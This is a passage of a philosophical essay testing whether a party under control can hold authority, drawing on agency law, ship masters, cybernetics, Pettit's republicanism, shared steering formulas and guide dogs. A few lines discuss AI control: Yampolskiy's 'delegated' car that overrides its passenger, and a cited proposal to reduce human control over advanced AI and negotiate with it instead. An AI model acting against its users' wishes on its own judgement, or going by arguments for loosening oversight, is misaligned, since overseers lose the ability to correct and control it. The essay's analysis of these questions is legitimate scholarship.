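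Yampolskiy has a more pessimistic view of delegation. The obedient self-driving car that Nyholm borrowed from him comes from a list of four kinds of control over AI. In Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, a passenger in a smart self-driving car says "Please stop the car!", and the kinds differ in what the car does:

- Under *explicit* control, it stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
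- Under *implicit* control, it stops at the first safe place, perhaps the shoulder of the road.
- Under *aligned* control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under *delegated* control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym because it believes that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Yampolskiy writes that in the last kind, the AI is in control. He concludes that people lose all control when they hand decisions to a superintelligent AI, so they can keep control or be safe, but not both. If this held for delegation in general, it would support the division argument. Any authority the controlled party gained would be control the controller had lost, and nobody could have authority while still under control.

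But the gym car is an odd example of delegation. The passenger hasn't asked it to look after her health, and nothing in the example suggests that she can tell it to drive on. In agency law, an agent who did this would have no actual authority, because she could not reasonably believe that the principal wanted it. An ordinary agent is closer to the aligned car because, according to DeMott, she must interpret her instructions as she reasonably understands the principal would wish when she acts. The list also omits an arrangement that human principals routinely use. A passenger who tells a chauffeur to stop wherever he thinks best on the way to Boston has delegated the choice of stops, but she keeps control of the journey because she can still overrule him.

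Yampolskiy is mainly concerned with a machine much more intelligent than its users, and the passenger may be unable to overrule such a machine. That would be a good reason not to delegate to it, but because of its capabilities, not because of the nature of delegation. The list also doesn't show that any of the cars has authority. The aligned car chooses the rest stop, but it may have no more standing to settle anything than the ship's autopilot has.

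### Is delegated authority only borrowed?

Defenders of the division argument can accept the law and the doctrine and still object that the agent's authority is borrowed and covers only means. The owner lends the buyer part of his authority, and she uses it for a purpose he chose. DeMott's account of agency gives this objection some legal support. In that account, an agent "elongates" the principal, or extends his reach, rather than replacing him as a trustee might. The contract the buyer signs is the owner's, so the decision seems to be his as well.

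That conclusion confuses making a decision with being bound by it. The contract binds the owner because the buyer decided to sign it. Suppose the owner would have preferred a gas oven, but nothing he said or did suggested this, and the buyer chooses an electric one for $9,000. She has actual authority, since she reasonably believed he wanted her to buy a suitable oven within the budget. He has to pay for the electric oven, even though he would have bought a gas one if the decision had been his.

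The origin of authority also doesn't show who has it now. Judges owe their positions to whoever appointed or elected them, but that doesn't mean those people decide the judges' cases. An agent differs from a judge because her principal can usually overrule her or take the authority back. Whether authority on those terms is real is a separate question.

Sometimes a principal gives up the right to overrule an agent. In *Reale v. Sotheby's*, one of the auction cases that DeMott discusses, a collector consigned his coins for sale and said he had told Sotheby's not to involve an expert he detested. Sotheby's consulted the expert anyway. The court found no breach of duty, because the contract gave Sotheby's complete discretion about which experts to consult. Sotheby's was still the collector's agent, but it did not have to follow his instructions on this question.

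The complaint that delegated authority covers only means is more accurate. The buyer does not decide whether the restaurant needs an oven, and the captain does not decide whether to withdraw. But authority over means is still authority, so the strong claim that a controlled party has none is false even if the complaint is correct. A supporter of the strong claim would have to add that choosing means is not really deciding, and whether that is true depends on whether thinking can be separated from execution.

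The master's authority over safety does not fit either half of the objection. Suppose the owner orders him to sail tonight because a late arrival in Rotterdam will cost $50,000. The master judges that the storm would endanger the crew, and he waits until morning. He is acting for the crew's safety, which the treaty protects whether or not the owner cares about it. The delay is not a means to the owner's goal, because the owner wanted to arrive on time. The master has not borrowed this authority from the owner either, because the owner could not have withheld it when appointing him.

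A supporter might answer that the master has borrowed his authority from the state. But the states that agreed to SOLAS do not decide whether this ship sails tonight. If the master had no authority because a state gave it to him, harbour masters and judges would have none either. Nor would the owner, whose power over his ship also depends on law, so the argument would no longer be about control.

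A better answer for the division argument is that the master's case is not really delegation, because the master got this authority from a law that bars the owner from interfering, not from the owner. The owner controls the destination and the master decides what safety requires, so they have authority over different matters. This answer seems right. The master's case refutes the strong claim, even when limited to the voyage, because the master is under the owner's control but has authority that the owner must respect. It does not refute the weak claim, which is about a single matter.

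The buyer is a better test of the weak claim. The owner could phone while she is comparing the three ovens and tell her which to buy, just as a shipowner might dictate the route. If he has control even when he doesn't phone, because he could, then his control and her authority apply to the same matter and the weak claim is false. A supporter of the claim must say either that the owner controls the choice only when he makes it, or that his unused power to phone already leaves her without authority. The first answer fits the argument's premise about control, but it means that many employers and principals control much less than people usually suppose.

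The master's case is also less clear in practice than in law. SOLAS forbids an owner to interfere, but an owner could still do so by letting it be known that masters who wait out storms do not get another contract. If his ships then sail on time in all weathers, he has a good deal of control over a decision that the law reserves for the master.

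## The reply that control runs both ways

The master of a ship also affects what the owner does. When the master radios that a port has closed, the owner picks another. Some critics of the division argument think all control is like this, with each side acting on the other. If they are right, it is hard to say which party sets the goals and which carries them out.

Some cyberneticians hold that the controller and the controlled control each other in every working control system, including a thermostat. Political philosophers in the republican tradition make the narrower claim that a person can control someone who restricts her.

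### Round the loop

The cyberneticist Ranulph Glanville (2004), in *The purpose of second-order cybernetics*, used the thermostat to argue that control is circular. A switch on the wall turns a boiler on and off, and most people would say that the switch controls the boiler. Suppose that the switch closes at 19.5°C and opens at 20.5°C. On a cold evening, this happens:

1. The room cools to 19.5 degrees, and the switch closes.
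2. The closed switch starts the boiler, which heats the room.
3. The room reaches 20.5 degrees, and its warmth opens the switch.
4. The open switch stops the boiler, and the room begins to cool again.

Whether the switch or the boiler looks like the controller depends on where the description begins. If it begins with the switch closing, the boiler looks like the controlled part, but it could just as well begin with the boiler heating the room and so operating the switch. Glanville asked what makes the switch turn on and off, and answered that it must be the boiler. He concluded that control lies between the two parts and is shared by them, and that controller and controlled are "at best just roles".

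He thought earlier cyberneticians had missed this because they were thinking about energy, and the signal from the room to the switch carries very little. But the signal carries information, and without it the switch would never move.

In a later column, *A (Cybernetic) Musing*, Glanville contrasted this kind of control with the ordinary idea of one party having power over another, as a dictator does. He wrote that cybernetic control is about keeping a balance by continually adjusting for errors, which are expected to keep occurring.

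### Which part has the goal

Glanville is right that the boiler's heat operates the switch. But in the division argument, control means that the controller's goal governs what happens, and the boiler doesn't control the switch in that sense.

Suppose the room loses one degree an hour when the boiler is off and gains two degrees an hour when it is on. To keep the room between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees, the boiler runs for 30 minutes and then is off for 60. With a boiler of twice the output, the room gains five degrees an hour, so the boiler runs for only 12 minutes at a time, but the temperature stays within the same limits. If the dial is turned up by two degrees, the room stays between 21.5 and 22.5 degrees with either boiler. The boiler affects when the switch moves, but the dial setting determines the temperature the system maintains.

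Principia Cybernetica Web builds this asymmetry into its definition of control. The boiler can change the temperature that the switch registers, but not the temperature at which the switch opens. According to the entry, two systems can control each other, but this is a combination of two one-way relations.

Glanville could reply that the objection about the dial assumes an outside observer's view. He belonged to second-order cybernetics, a school that counts the observer as part of the system. Someone who watches a thermostat from outside sees the room return to 20 degrees after every disturbance. In Glanville's view, this observer supplies the idea of a purpose by connecting the machine's behaviour with that temperature. An observer inside the system cannot make that connection, and can never know whether the system has a goal.

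This may be a fair point about the word "purpose", but the experiment with the dial doesn't depend on that word. Turning the dial up makes the room warmer and fitting a bigger boiler doesn't, whatever the person doing it believes about goals. Glanville's later column also describes the switch, but not the boiler, as comparing the room's temperature with a desired one.

A better answer would be that the switch has no goal of its own either, because a person set the dial. That seems right, but it makes the person the controller and gives the boiler no share in the control. If she turns the dial up because she feels cold, the room has influenced her, but the cold doesn't determine whether she chooses 21 degrees or 23.

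Even if Glanville were right about thermostats, that would do little to help critics of the division argument. Suppose a prison warder locks a man in solitary confinement whenever he shouts and lets him out when he is quiet. The prisoner's behaviour determines what the warder does, much as the boiler's heat determines whether the switch is on or off. By Glanville's reasoning they control each other, but the prisoner has no say over how long he spends in the cell.

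Glanville would probably object that the warder's control is domineering. In a footnote to the column, he distinguished control that constrains a system from control that helps it reach a goal. He held that only the second kind is shared, and used the law of requisite variety to explain this. But if some control is not shared, a supporter can limit the division argument to that kind, which includes the cases that worry its critics most.

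Two parties really control each other only if each has a goal and some way of making the other serve it. Suppose the ship's master has family in Antwerp and knows that the owner hates to pay for waiting time. He exaggerates the queues at Rotterdam, and so gets the owner to send the ship to Antwerp nearly every month. He acts on the owner only by giving him information, as the boiler acts on the switch. But unlike the boiler, he has a goal, and that goal determines which port the owner chooses. The owner controls the master in most other respects.

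The master's trick complicates the division argument, because the owner still gives the order and everyone treats the choice of port as his. Whether he has authority over the port while the master manipulates him depends on whether authority is a right or a fact about whose will prevails.

### Systems that outsiders can only disturb

Glanville thought that everything in the loop shares control. Watson and Brezovec come closer to saying that nothing has control, because they hold that outsiders can only perturb a social system. Chin and colleagues explain that Watson and Brezovec build on the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann and others, and regard social systems as autopoietic. Autopoietic systems reproduce themselves through their own operations, which also determine how they respond to a disturbance. Watson and Brezovec write that political systems resemble "turbulent ecologies" more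 than machines.

Suppose a government taxes sugary drinks. One manufacturer changes its recipe, another sells smaller bottles, and a third raises its prices. The finance minister ordered none of these responses and may not have expected them. Watson and Brezovec would advise her to give up the idea of control and practise what they call "attunement", which means intervening in ways that fit how the system already works.

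Chin and colleagues, who think attunement is close to control, would say that the minister has imperfect control if she can reliably reduce how much sugar people drink by changing manufacturers' incentives. They add that without the word "control" it would be harder to distinguish her from a minister whose taxes achieve nothing. This is convincing as long as her results are reliable. If she can only hope that her taxes work, she has influence rather than control, and Watson and Brezovec are right about her.

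Their view gives critics of the division argument some support, because a manufacturer that invents a new recipe is doing more than carrying out the minister's decision. But responding in one's own way is different from having authority. Bees respond to smoke in ways a beekeeper could not order them to, and the beekeeper relies on those responses when he opens the hive. The manufacturer, unlike the bees, has authority over its recipe, but that is because the law leaves recipes to manufacturers. It would have the same authority if its response to the tax were completely predictable.

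### The key to the alcohol cabinet

The political version of the reply begins with a man who arranges his own restriction. He wants to drink less, so he gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet, and she promises to return it only with a day's notice. On Friday night he asks for the key and she refuses. Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) takes this example from *On the People's Terms*, a 2012 book by the political philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit thinks the friend restricts the man's choice, but under the man's control.

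In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit (2019) makes the same point with the example of a passport. Its owner has been spending too much on impulsive weekends abroad, so he gives it to someone else and tells them to return it only at a week's notice.

These examples are part of a theory of freedom that Pettit traces back to admirers of the Roman Republic. On this theory, other people dominate a person if they have the power to interfere in her choices and she does not control that power, even if they never use it. The friend with the key doesn't dominate the man as long as she follows his terms. If she keeps the key because he has annoyed her, or because she has decided for herself that he should stop drinking, she imposes her own will and dominates him.

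The political scientist Nicholas Dzoba explains in *Guarding Against Imperium* that Pettit defines control in two parts. A person must have some influence over the process that leads to a result, and must use it to direct the process in a way that helps ensure a suitable result. In Pettit's phrase, the influence must make "a designed difference". The boiler's effect on the switch is not designed, but the man with the cabinet does make a designed difference, because he chose the terms on which his friend would refuse him.

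The friend's promise doesn't by itself give the man control over her. Pettit insists that the limits on someone's power must come from outside her own will, and a promise works mostly through the will of the person who made it. If the friend breaks her word and keeps the key for a month, the man controls her only if he can do something about it, such as calling a locksmith.

A supporter of the division argument can accept the whole example. The man set the goal of drinking less and wrote the rules, and on Friday night his friend only applies them. He still does the thinking, and she carries out what he decided. She restricts him but doesn't control him, because she is serving his goal.

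Suppose instead that he asks her to judge each evening whether he is fit to have the key, and keeps the right to end the arrangement at a day's notice. On Friday she decides that he has had a bad week and should stay sober. She now controls his drinking that night, because her goal governs it and he can't get the key back before Saturday. He still has authority over whether the arrangement continues, so the case is a counterexample to the strong claim.

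### Citizens and the state that coerces them

Pettit extends the passport example to the state. In his view, a state can make laws, collect taxes and punish disobedience without dominating its citizens if they share equally in controlling it.

Pettit admits that citizens differ from the passport's owner. Unlike the owner, who set up his own arrangement, citizens today did not set up the state. Pettit answers that states are an irreversible legacy of history and that nobody is now imposing their existence on anyone else. The state also has power over millions of people, so no citizen can dictate its terms alone. Pettit replies that a citizen who demanded more control than everyone else would be trying to dominate them.

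Citizens also disagree too much to choose the terms unanimously. Pettit thinks a system of influence over government may be enough if it is equally open to everyone and produces constraints that everyone is ready to accept. He proposes a test of whether such a system works. Suppose a zoning decision lowers the value of someone's house. If citizens really share control of the state, she can regard the decision as bad luck, like storm damage, and has no reason to resent it as the act of somebody else's will.

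Besides elections, Pettit wants independent bodies to draw electoral districts and publish economic data, safeguards against the influence of the rich, and opportunities to challenge the government in the courts, in the media and on the streets. In *Democratic control*, Pettit (2013) requires citizens' influence to be "unconditioned", meaning that they must not have it merely because the government allows it. In a lecture handout, Pettit (2024) distinguished control over the constitution, which citizens have through procedures for amending it, from control over what the government does under it.

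Dzoba doubts that these institutions would give citizens enough control. Legislators write the laws, and voters who influence legislators may still be unable to steer legislation the way they want. He suggests giving ordinary citizens institutional ways to check legislators and affect legislation more directly.

Simpson has a more basic doubt about whether an equal share of influence amounts to control. Suppose a gang attacks one of its own members, who has had as much influence on what the gang does as any other member. He plainly does not control the attack. Simpson argues that a citizen with a tiny share in a collective decision doesn't control it either, even if all the shares are equal.

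Anyone who uses popular control against the division argument faces a serious difficulty. The electorate may have authority over the government, but the government taxes and imprisons people individually. A supporter of the argument can therefore say that the electorate has authority and the taxpayer is under control, so no single party is both. To answer this, a critic needs an individual who both has authority and is under control, such as a mayor who decides the police budget and must also stop her car when a police officer tells her to.

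### Can the people gang up on one person?

Simpson's main objection is that popular control creates a new danger, because a people strong enough to resist the state must also be strong enough to interfere with any individual. Pettit holds that an uncontrolled power to interfere is domination, so it seems that either the state or the people will always dominate each citizen.

Simpson supports this with a story about three masters and a slave. No master can interfere with the slave on her own, but any two can do it together. In one version, one master is ready to interfere and the other two are too kind to join in. Each of the kind masters dominates the slave, because he would suffer if either of them changed her mind. In another version, all three are kind. Simpson argues that the slave is still dominated, since he would be wise to keep his masters happy and only their goodwill holds them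 back.

One way to resist this conclusion is to consider each person separately. Simpson discusses a test devised by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, under which somebody has power over another person if he would succeed in interfering when he wanted to and everybody else's will stayed the same. When all three masters are kind, none of them would succeed. But Simpson points out that this test also misses powers that people do have. Holidaymakers on a beach can save a drowning swimmer by forming a human chain, though none of them could do it alone. The people's power to overthrow a government is similar. If Pettit counts that power as real, Simpson argues, he must count the masters' joint power as real too.

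In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) set out Simpson's argument in ten steps and reject only the claim that groups who might act together already have the ability to do so. They imagine a woman who runs through a park every evening. Any two of her neighbours could overpower her if they attacked together. But two neighbours who both wanted to attack her could not do it as a team unless they knew that they shared the wish and both knew of a plan, such as a time and place to meet. Finding out whether someone else shares the wish is risky, because a neighbour who suggests an attack to the wrong person may be isolated. Lovett and Pettit conclude that most pairs of neighbours have no power over the runner, although they might acquire it.

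Some groups do meet these conditions. Lovett and Pettit describe a Black customer who enters a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers dominate him even if nobody speaks, because they all know that if one of them tells him to leave, the others will help to throw him out.

A democratic people can likewise be ready to act against a government that breaks the constitution, because citizens know that others will support a protest and that civic groups can organise one. Lovett and Pettit argue that this doesn't make the people ready to attack an individual, because the norms that lead them to defend the constitution should also lead them to condemn anyone who tried to organise such an attack.

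This is a good answer to the claim that popular control must give the people power over every individual, but it is less reassuring about members of unpopular groups. Lovett and Pettit write about "random" individuals, but the customers in their café know whom they would throw out. A public that would march to defend an election might also drive out a religious minority, and the organisations behind the march could help. Whether constitutional norms prevent this depends on whom people think they protect.

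The reply also has the odd consequence that the slave may have good reason to fear three masters who do not yet dominate him. Lovett and Pettit concede that the three could easily reach an understanding, but hold that the masters do not dominate him until they are in a position to act together. Kolodny sees the basic problem in such relationships as subordination, or inferior social standing, and his view may fit this slave better. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) compares the two ideas and still defends the republican account.

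A critic of the division argument, however, has to find a controlled party whose decision settles something. Showing that nobody dominates a person is not enough, because the runner may be free of domination and still have no say over when the park closes.

### The owner on board

Suppose the shipowner travels on his own ship to Rotterdam, the port he chose. When a storm begins, the master orders everyone off the deck. The owner refuses to go, and two sailors carry him below. The master controls where the owner spends the storm, even though the owner still controls where the ship is going.

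Control runs both ways here, and each man has authority over something that the other must accept. The master's authority over safety was already a counterexample to the strong claim. The owner is also controlled when he is on board, yet he keeps his authority over the port even when he is carried below. The example shows this because each man has a goal that governs a different matter, and mutual influence alone would not have shown it.

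It doesn't refute the weak claim, because the port and the deck are different matters. Control at different levels is a harder test, since both levels can concern the same thing. The man with the alcohol cabinet decides whether his friend keeps the key, and she decides whether he drinks tonight. A supporter can still defend the weak claim by treating these as separate matters too. The same defense works for voters, who choose a government every four years and must obey its laws in between.

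Because the man must give a day's notice to get the key back, he controls the arrangement but not tonight's drinking. If he could take the key back whenever he liked, he would control both, and his friend would be in the same position as a ship's master whose owner could dictate the route but never does.

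## The reply that control can be cooperative

On the voyage to Rotterdam, the owner chose the port and the master decided who could stay on deck. Some critics think two parties can also work on a single matter together, sharing both the thinking and the doing. If they are right, control does not have to give goal-setting to one party and execution to the other.

### Reasoning together

A ship's mate wants to pass south of a storm, but the master is inclined to go north. She could hide a forecast that favours the northern route, or threaten to tell the owner that the master drinks. She could also show him every forecast and argue for going south. Pettit uses the term "alien control" for the control she would have if she deceived or threatened him, and distinguishes it from the influence people have when they reason together. If she argues instead, the master can accept or reject her reasons,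 so the choice is still his, however strongly they influence him.

The difference lies in what happens to the master's options. For Pettit, removing, replacing or misrepresenting an option is interference, and so is a credible threat to do any of these. Hiding the forecast misrepresents the northern route. The threat replaces "go north" with "go north and have the owner hear about the drinking". An honest argument leaves both routes open and gives the master a better idea of what each would be like.

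Honest argument may not be control. According to Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, one agent controls another's choice if he can hinder it at will. This includes "standby" control, in which he has that power but doesn't use it. A mate who can only argue has no such power, so she doesn't control the master. An owner who phones with the same arguments for the southern route does have it, because he can dismiss the master for going north.

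Pettit's definition of control also excludes offers of reward. He holds that offering someone a reward does not hinder his choice, because he can refuse it and still have all the options he had before. On this definition, a company that offers its drivers a bonus for speed does not control them by doing so, although Chin and colleagues count bonuses among the ways a company controls its drivers. Anyone who relies on Pettit's definition to show that reasoning isn't control must also accept that such bonuses aren't control.

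The working definition of control leads to the same answer about the mate for a different reason. By that definition, she controls the master if she can make his conduct reliably serve her goals. Even if he took her advice in forty storms out of forty, whether she could do that depends on what he would have done if her goals had conflicted with the evidence. Suppose that on one of those days she had wanted to go north to meet a friend, and all the forecasts had favoured going south. If the master would have seen that her case was poor and gone south, he was following the evidence, and she couldn't make his conduct serve whatever goal she had. But if he would have gone north because she said so, he was no longer weighing her reasons, and she did control him.

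Reasoning together therefore leaves the master's authority intact, but it is not a counterexample to the division argument, because nobody controls the master. Critics need a case in which the parties cooperate and one still controls the other.

### Sharing the steering

In some cars and aircraft, a person and a machine steer at the same time. Engineers who design these vehicles distinguish four ideas. *Ability* is having the means and skill to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out. *Authority* is what a party is allowed to do, and the designer usually assigns it in advance. *Control* is actually influencing the situation so that it develops as the party prefers. *Responsibility* is having a duty beforehand and being liable to blame afterwards.

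The engineers also have a rule that no party should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than authority. A system that can't see through fog should not have permission to overtake in fog, and a driver should not take the blame for a swerve that she had no permission or means to prevent.

One of their models for this kind of cooperation is a rider on a horse. The horse is stronger and faster, but the rider usually has the higher authority. The rider controls the horse's movements quite directly on a tight rein and less directly on a loose one, where the horse does more for itself but the rider keeps most of the responsibility. In an emergency, the horse may react before the rider notices any danger, which the engineers treat as an exception to the rider's higher authority.

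A horse on a loose rein does much more than a thermostat. But authority in the engineers' sense is only permission, and a lane-keeping system has it as soon as its designers allow it to turn the wheels. Permission to contribute to an outcome is less than the standing to settle it, as a simple formula for steering shows:

u = a·h + (1 − a)·m

Here h is the driver's steering input, m is the machine's, and u is the angle at which the wheels actually turn. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the driver's share of the blend. With a = 0.7, the formula gives these results:

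- The driver steers 10 degrees right to avoid a pothole, and the machine's input is zero. The wheels turn 7 degrees right.
- The driver steers 10 degrees right, and the machine steers 10 degrees left. The wheels turn 7 − 3 = 4 degrees right.
- The machine still steers 10 degrees left, and the driver, who can see that the car isn't turning enough, steers about 18.6 degrees right. The wheels turn 10 degrees right.

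The last result shows that the driver can compensate for the machine's input by steering harder, as long as that input stays the same, so a = 0.7 doesn't mean she gets her way 70 per cent of the time. If neither input can exceed 30 degrees and the machine steers 30 degrees left, she can still turn the wheels 12 degrees right by steering 30 degrees right. With a = 0.3, the same inputs would turn the wheels 12 degrees left.

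All this assumes that a stays fixed. Engineers distinguish the authority to steer from the authority to change how the steering is shared, and the second is a much better guide to who can decide where the car goes. If the driver can set a to 1 by pressing a button and the machine can only suggest a change, the machine keeps its 30 per cent only as long as she lets it. If the machine can set a to 0 when its sensors detect an imminent collision, the driver keeps her 70 per cent only until that happens. If neither can change a during the journey, the designer settled the shares before it began. The steering may feel the same in all of these cars until one party changes a.

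A party's current share of control can matter very little, as it does between airline pilots. At any moment one pilot flies and the other assists, so the pilot flying has a share of 1. They use a fixed form of words to hand over the controls. But the captain can take over at any time, even if the co-pilot is better at that particular landing, so a co-pilot can have full control of the plane without the power to keep it.

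Engineers disagree about whether the human or the machine should have final authority. Human-centred automation requires that the human have it. *A theoretical framework for designing human-centered automotive automation systems* argues that a good way of handing over control can help in critical situations even when the system makes the final decision, and proposes that the division of control adapt as the situation changes. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use probability theory to defend letting a machine initiate a transfer of authority.

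A driver may not be able to react in time, which is a good reason to let the machine brake. But being better able to decide something doesn't by itself give anyone the standing to decide it. A passenger with faster reflexes than the driver, for example, has no right to grab the wheel. The designers or the driver have to give the machine permission, and if they can withdraw it at will, the machine's position resembles that of an agent whose principal can overrule her.

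### Two people and one temperature

The share a matters only when the two inputs differ. If driver and machine both steer 10 degrees right, the wheels turn 10 degrees right whether a is 0.7 or 0.1. The sociologist Kent McClelland's work on *collective control* helps explain the problems that disagreement causes. In collective control, several controllers act on the same variable, each trying to bring it to its own reference value.

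Two people share a room, and each has a device that can heat or cool it. The first wants 20 degrees and the second wants 22. Each works harder the further the temperature p is from the value r that he or she wants. How much harder depends on a number g, called the gain:

effort = g·(r − p)

Let one unit of effort change the temperature by one degree, and let d be the temperature the room would have if neither of them did anything. In the simplest version, the temperature is d plus the sum of the efforts. Putting the formula for effort into that sum and solving for p gives:

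p = (d + sum of g·r) / (1 + sum of g)

If the gains are 100 and 300 and d is zero, the numerator is 100 × 20 + 300 × 22 = 8,600 and the denominator is 401, so the temperature settles at about 21.45 degrees. The first person's effort is about −145 (cooling), and the second's is about +166 (heating). Together they exert about 311 units of effort, of which all but about 21 cancel out.

If both had wanted 22 degrees, both would have been heating, with efforts of about 5.5 and 16.5, and the room would have settled at about 21.95. Disagreeing by two degrees makes them work about fourteen times as hard for nearly the same temperature. They act on the room's temperature in both cases, but they cooperate only when they share a goal.

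Somebody who saw only the thermometer might not notice the conflict. If an open window lowers d by 10 degrees, the temperature in the room where the two people disagree falls by less than three hundredths of a degree, as if one good thermostat were set to 21.5, the average of the two reference values weighted by the gains. The pair control the temperature in the sense that they hold it steady, but neither of them chose 21.5, alone or with the other. This is awkward for the division argument's account of control, in which some goal always governs, and at least as awkward for the critics, since neither person's decision has prevailed.

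The formula also shows how people who are individually weak can together overpower someone stronger. Thirty people with a gain of 10 each, all wanting 22 degrees, have the same effect as one person with a gain of 300. If one of the thirty gives up, the temperature changes by about a hundredth of a degree. Busseniers (2016) reports in *Is external control important for internal control?* that McClelland argued in 1994 that social power is alignment of this kind. When many people pursue the same goal, it is hard for anyone to do something different, although none of them could prevent it alone.

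Like McClelland, the psychologist Rick Marken works with perceptual control theory, which treats people as control systems that act to keep what they perceive close to what they want. In *Social Control* (1992), a collection of exchanges by Bourbon, Cziko and colleagues, he calls reciprocal control "a crazy notion". When he lifts a glass, he puts it where he wants it, and if the glass also had some control over where it went, he would be in conflict with it. He allows exceptions when two parties are trying to cooperate or when they control variables that don't conflict. For example, an experimenter can control how fast a pigeon pecks while the pigeon controls how much food it gets.

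Marken thinks even these arrangements can break down. The pigeon may be unable to peck as fast as the experimenter demands, and one of two cooperating people may come to feel the situation is unfair. He describes his own job as a compromise in which the company controls what he does and he controls how much money he gets. He would like more money and the company would probably like more work, but both put up with the difference. Their goals only partly overlap, and they cooperate as long as each finds the result good enough.

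Separating the variables would avoid the conflict altogether. Busseniers distinguishes internal control, the ability to affect what one cares about, from external control, the ability to determine what happens to others. In one of his models, each of two agents fixes the variable that matters to the other. Two neighbours would be in this position if a builder crossed the wires of their thermostats. Each would have complete control over the other's temperature and none over her own, and kindness wouldn't fully solve the problem, because neither would know exactly what the other wanted. Uncrossing the wires would give each neighbour control over her own flat's temperature and remove her control over the other's.

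### Whether anybody is still under control

The neighbours with uncrossed wires get on well because neither controls the other. The two people who both want 22 degrees control the room together, but neither controls the other. Defenders of the division argument can object more generally that when parties share both the thinking and the doing, the group is the controller, and it controls a car, a room or a ship. On this view, none of the parties is controlled, so the critics cannot cite such cases to show that a controlled party has authority.

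Some people who recommend cooperation also describe it as a replacement for constraint rather than a gentler form of it. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, propose that humans gradually reduce their control over an advanced AI and eventually negotiate with it instead.

The objection is right about the people in the room, but it overlooks that groups also control their own members. A string quartet might choose every tempo unanimously. If the cellist then drags in the slow movement, the other three stop and make her start again. The quartet controls her tempo, even though it could not have adopted that tempo without her agreement.

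This is the closest cooperation comes to refuting the weak claim, because the cellist is controlled in a matter she helped to decide. But all four players had to agree on the tempo, so a defender of the weak claim can say that the authority belongs to the quartet. That answer is consistent, though saying that she has "no authority" makes her position sound worse than it is. She could have blocked the tempo, unlike a hired player who had to follow the quartet's instructions.

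### A guide dog at the kerb

A guide dog and its handler also cooperate, and there is less doubt that one controls the other. The handler decides where they are going and gives the directions, as the American Kennel Club's *7 Things You Probably Didn't Know About Guide Dogs* explains. The dog looks out for hazards the handler can't detect, such as a blocked path or something hanging at head height, and may refuse a command that would put the handler in danger.

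Crossing a road requires both the handler and the guide dog. According to *Seeing Eye Dogs*, a page from the American guide-dog school The Seeing Eye, the handler listens for traffic moving parallel to the crossing, then says "forward." The dog watches for cars that turn across their path or run the lights. If it isn't safe to cross, the dog disobeys the command until it is, which trainers call *intelligent disobedience*.

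Dogs learn to refuse only after they have learned to obey. The Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025) describes how trainers first teach the basics, such as walking in harness, and then stage hazards. In one exercise, a handler tells the dog to go forward while a silent electric scooter speeds past, and the trainers praise the dog if it waits. They also reward it for following commands correctly, so it has to learn when to obey and when to refuse, which takes months. Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience* reports that twenty or thirty years ago, trainers taught the skill using unpleasant consequences.

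These accounts differ on how much the dog thinks. Whole Dog Journal describes a dog that uses its own judgement and should stand still however strongly the handler urges it on. PetPlace's *Training a Guide Dog* describes a carefully conditioned dog that doesn't necessarily understand the danger and may forget the behaviour if the handler stops praising it. Both are popular guides for dog owners, so neither is strong evidence about how dogs think. If PetPlace is right, the dog may be closer to the clerk who rejects every late application than to the captain who sends half his company to the ford.

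The handler controls the dog even though they walk to the chemist's as a team, so the objection that cooperation leaves nobody under control fails here. They go there because she chose it, and if she had chosen the park, the dog would have taken her there instead. Her goal determines where they go and the dog reliably serves it, which is enough for control even by the strict standards of the division argument.

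At the kerb, though, the two are like the people at Rescher's pipe, who must both open their valves before any water flows. Either can keep the pair on the pavement, the handler by saying nothing or the dog by refusing to move, but neither can get the pair across alone. The handler could let go of the harness and step out, but then she would be crossing without her guide. She controls the journey but not the dog's decision to wait, so the case doesn't refute the weak claim. Whether it refutes the strong claim depends on whether a dog can have authority over anything.

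In practice, when the dog refuses to cross, the pair waits. The handler has good reason to accept the refusal because it helps her get across safely, and the philosopher Joseph Raz thought that legitimate authority serves its subjects in roughly this way. But a dog that freezes at the sight of a plastic bag also keeps its handler on the pavement, and nobody would say it had the right to keep her there. The dog's refusals have a purpose because of its training, and the handler takes them seriously because she trusts it. The dog probably doesn't think of itself as entitled to anything.

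The example of a human guide avoids this difficulty. A blind woman hires a man to walk with her through a city. He takes her down every street she chooses, and she will dismiss him if he doesn't. They have also agreed that until the walk is over he will hold her back from traffic, even if she insists on crossing. Like Pettit's drinker, who couldn't get his key back on demand, she can't cancel this arrangement on the spot. So the guide has authority over when they step into the road, while she controls where he takes her.

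Her wish to be safe leaves as much to the guide's judgement as the owner's order to sail to Rotterdam left to the master's, although a defender of the strong claim can still say that the guide only carries out her wish.

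## Whether thinking can be fully separated from execution

If we say that the blind woman's guide only carries out her wish, we assume that someone can carry out a wish without deciding anything. That is easier to believe of an autopilot than of the guide, who has to judge whether an approaching van will stop.

The division argument works only if the thinking can be separated from the work wherever one party controls another, so a few cases like the autopilot are not enough to support it. Where the two can't be separated, the argument's supporters have to say either that the worker isn't really under control or that he does decide something.

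### Taylor's planning room

The American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor made the best-known attempt to separate thinking from execution. In the factories he knew, even good managers left the method of work to the workman and hoped that better pay would bring out his effort and ingenuity. Taylor (1911), in *Principles of Scientific Management*, called this "initiative and incentive" and wanted to replace it. His managers collected what the workmen knew about their trades, studied it with a stopwatch and turned it into rules. Staff in a planning room then wrote out each man's task at least a day ahead, usually specifying what to do, how to do it and how long it should take. If he finished in time, he earned 30 to 100 per cent more than his ordinary wage.

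Taylor gave two reasons for moving planning to an office. He said that a man cannot work at a machine and a desk at the same time, and that planning usually takes a different type of man from execution. The first reason is weak, since a machinist could plan in the morning and cut metal in the afternoon. The second sounds much like Aristotle's view that some people are naturally suited to planning and others to carrying out the plans.

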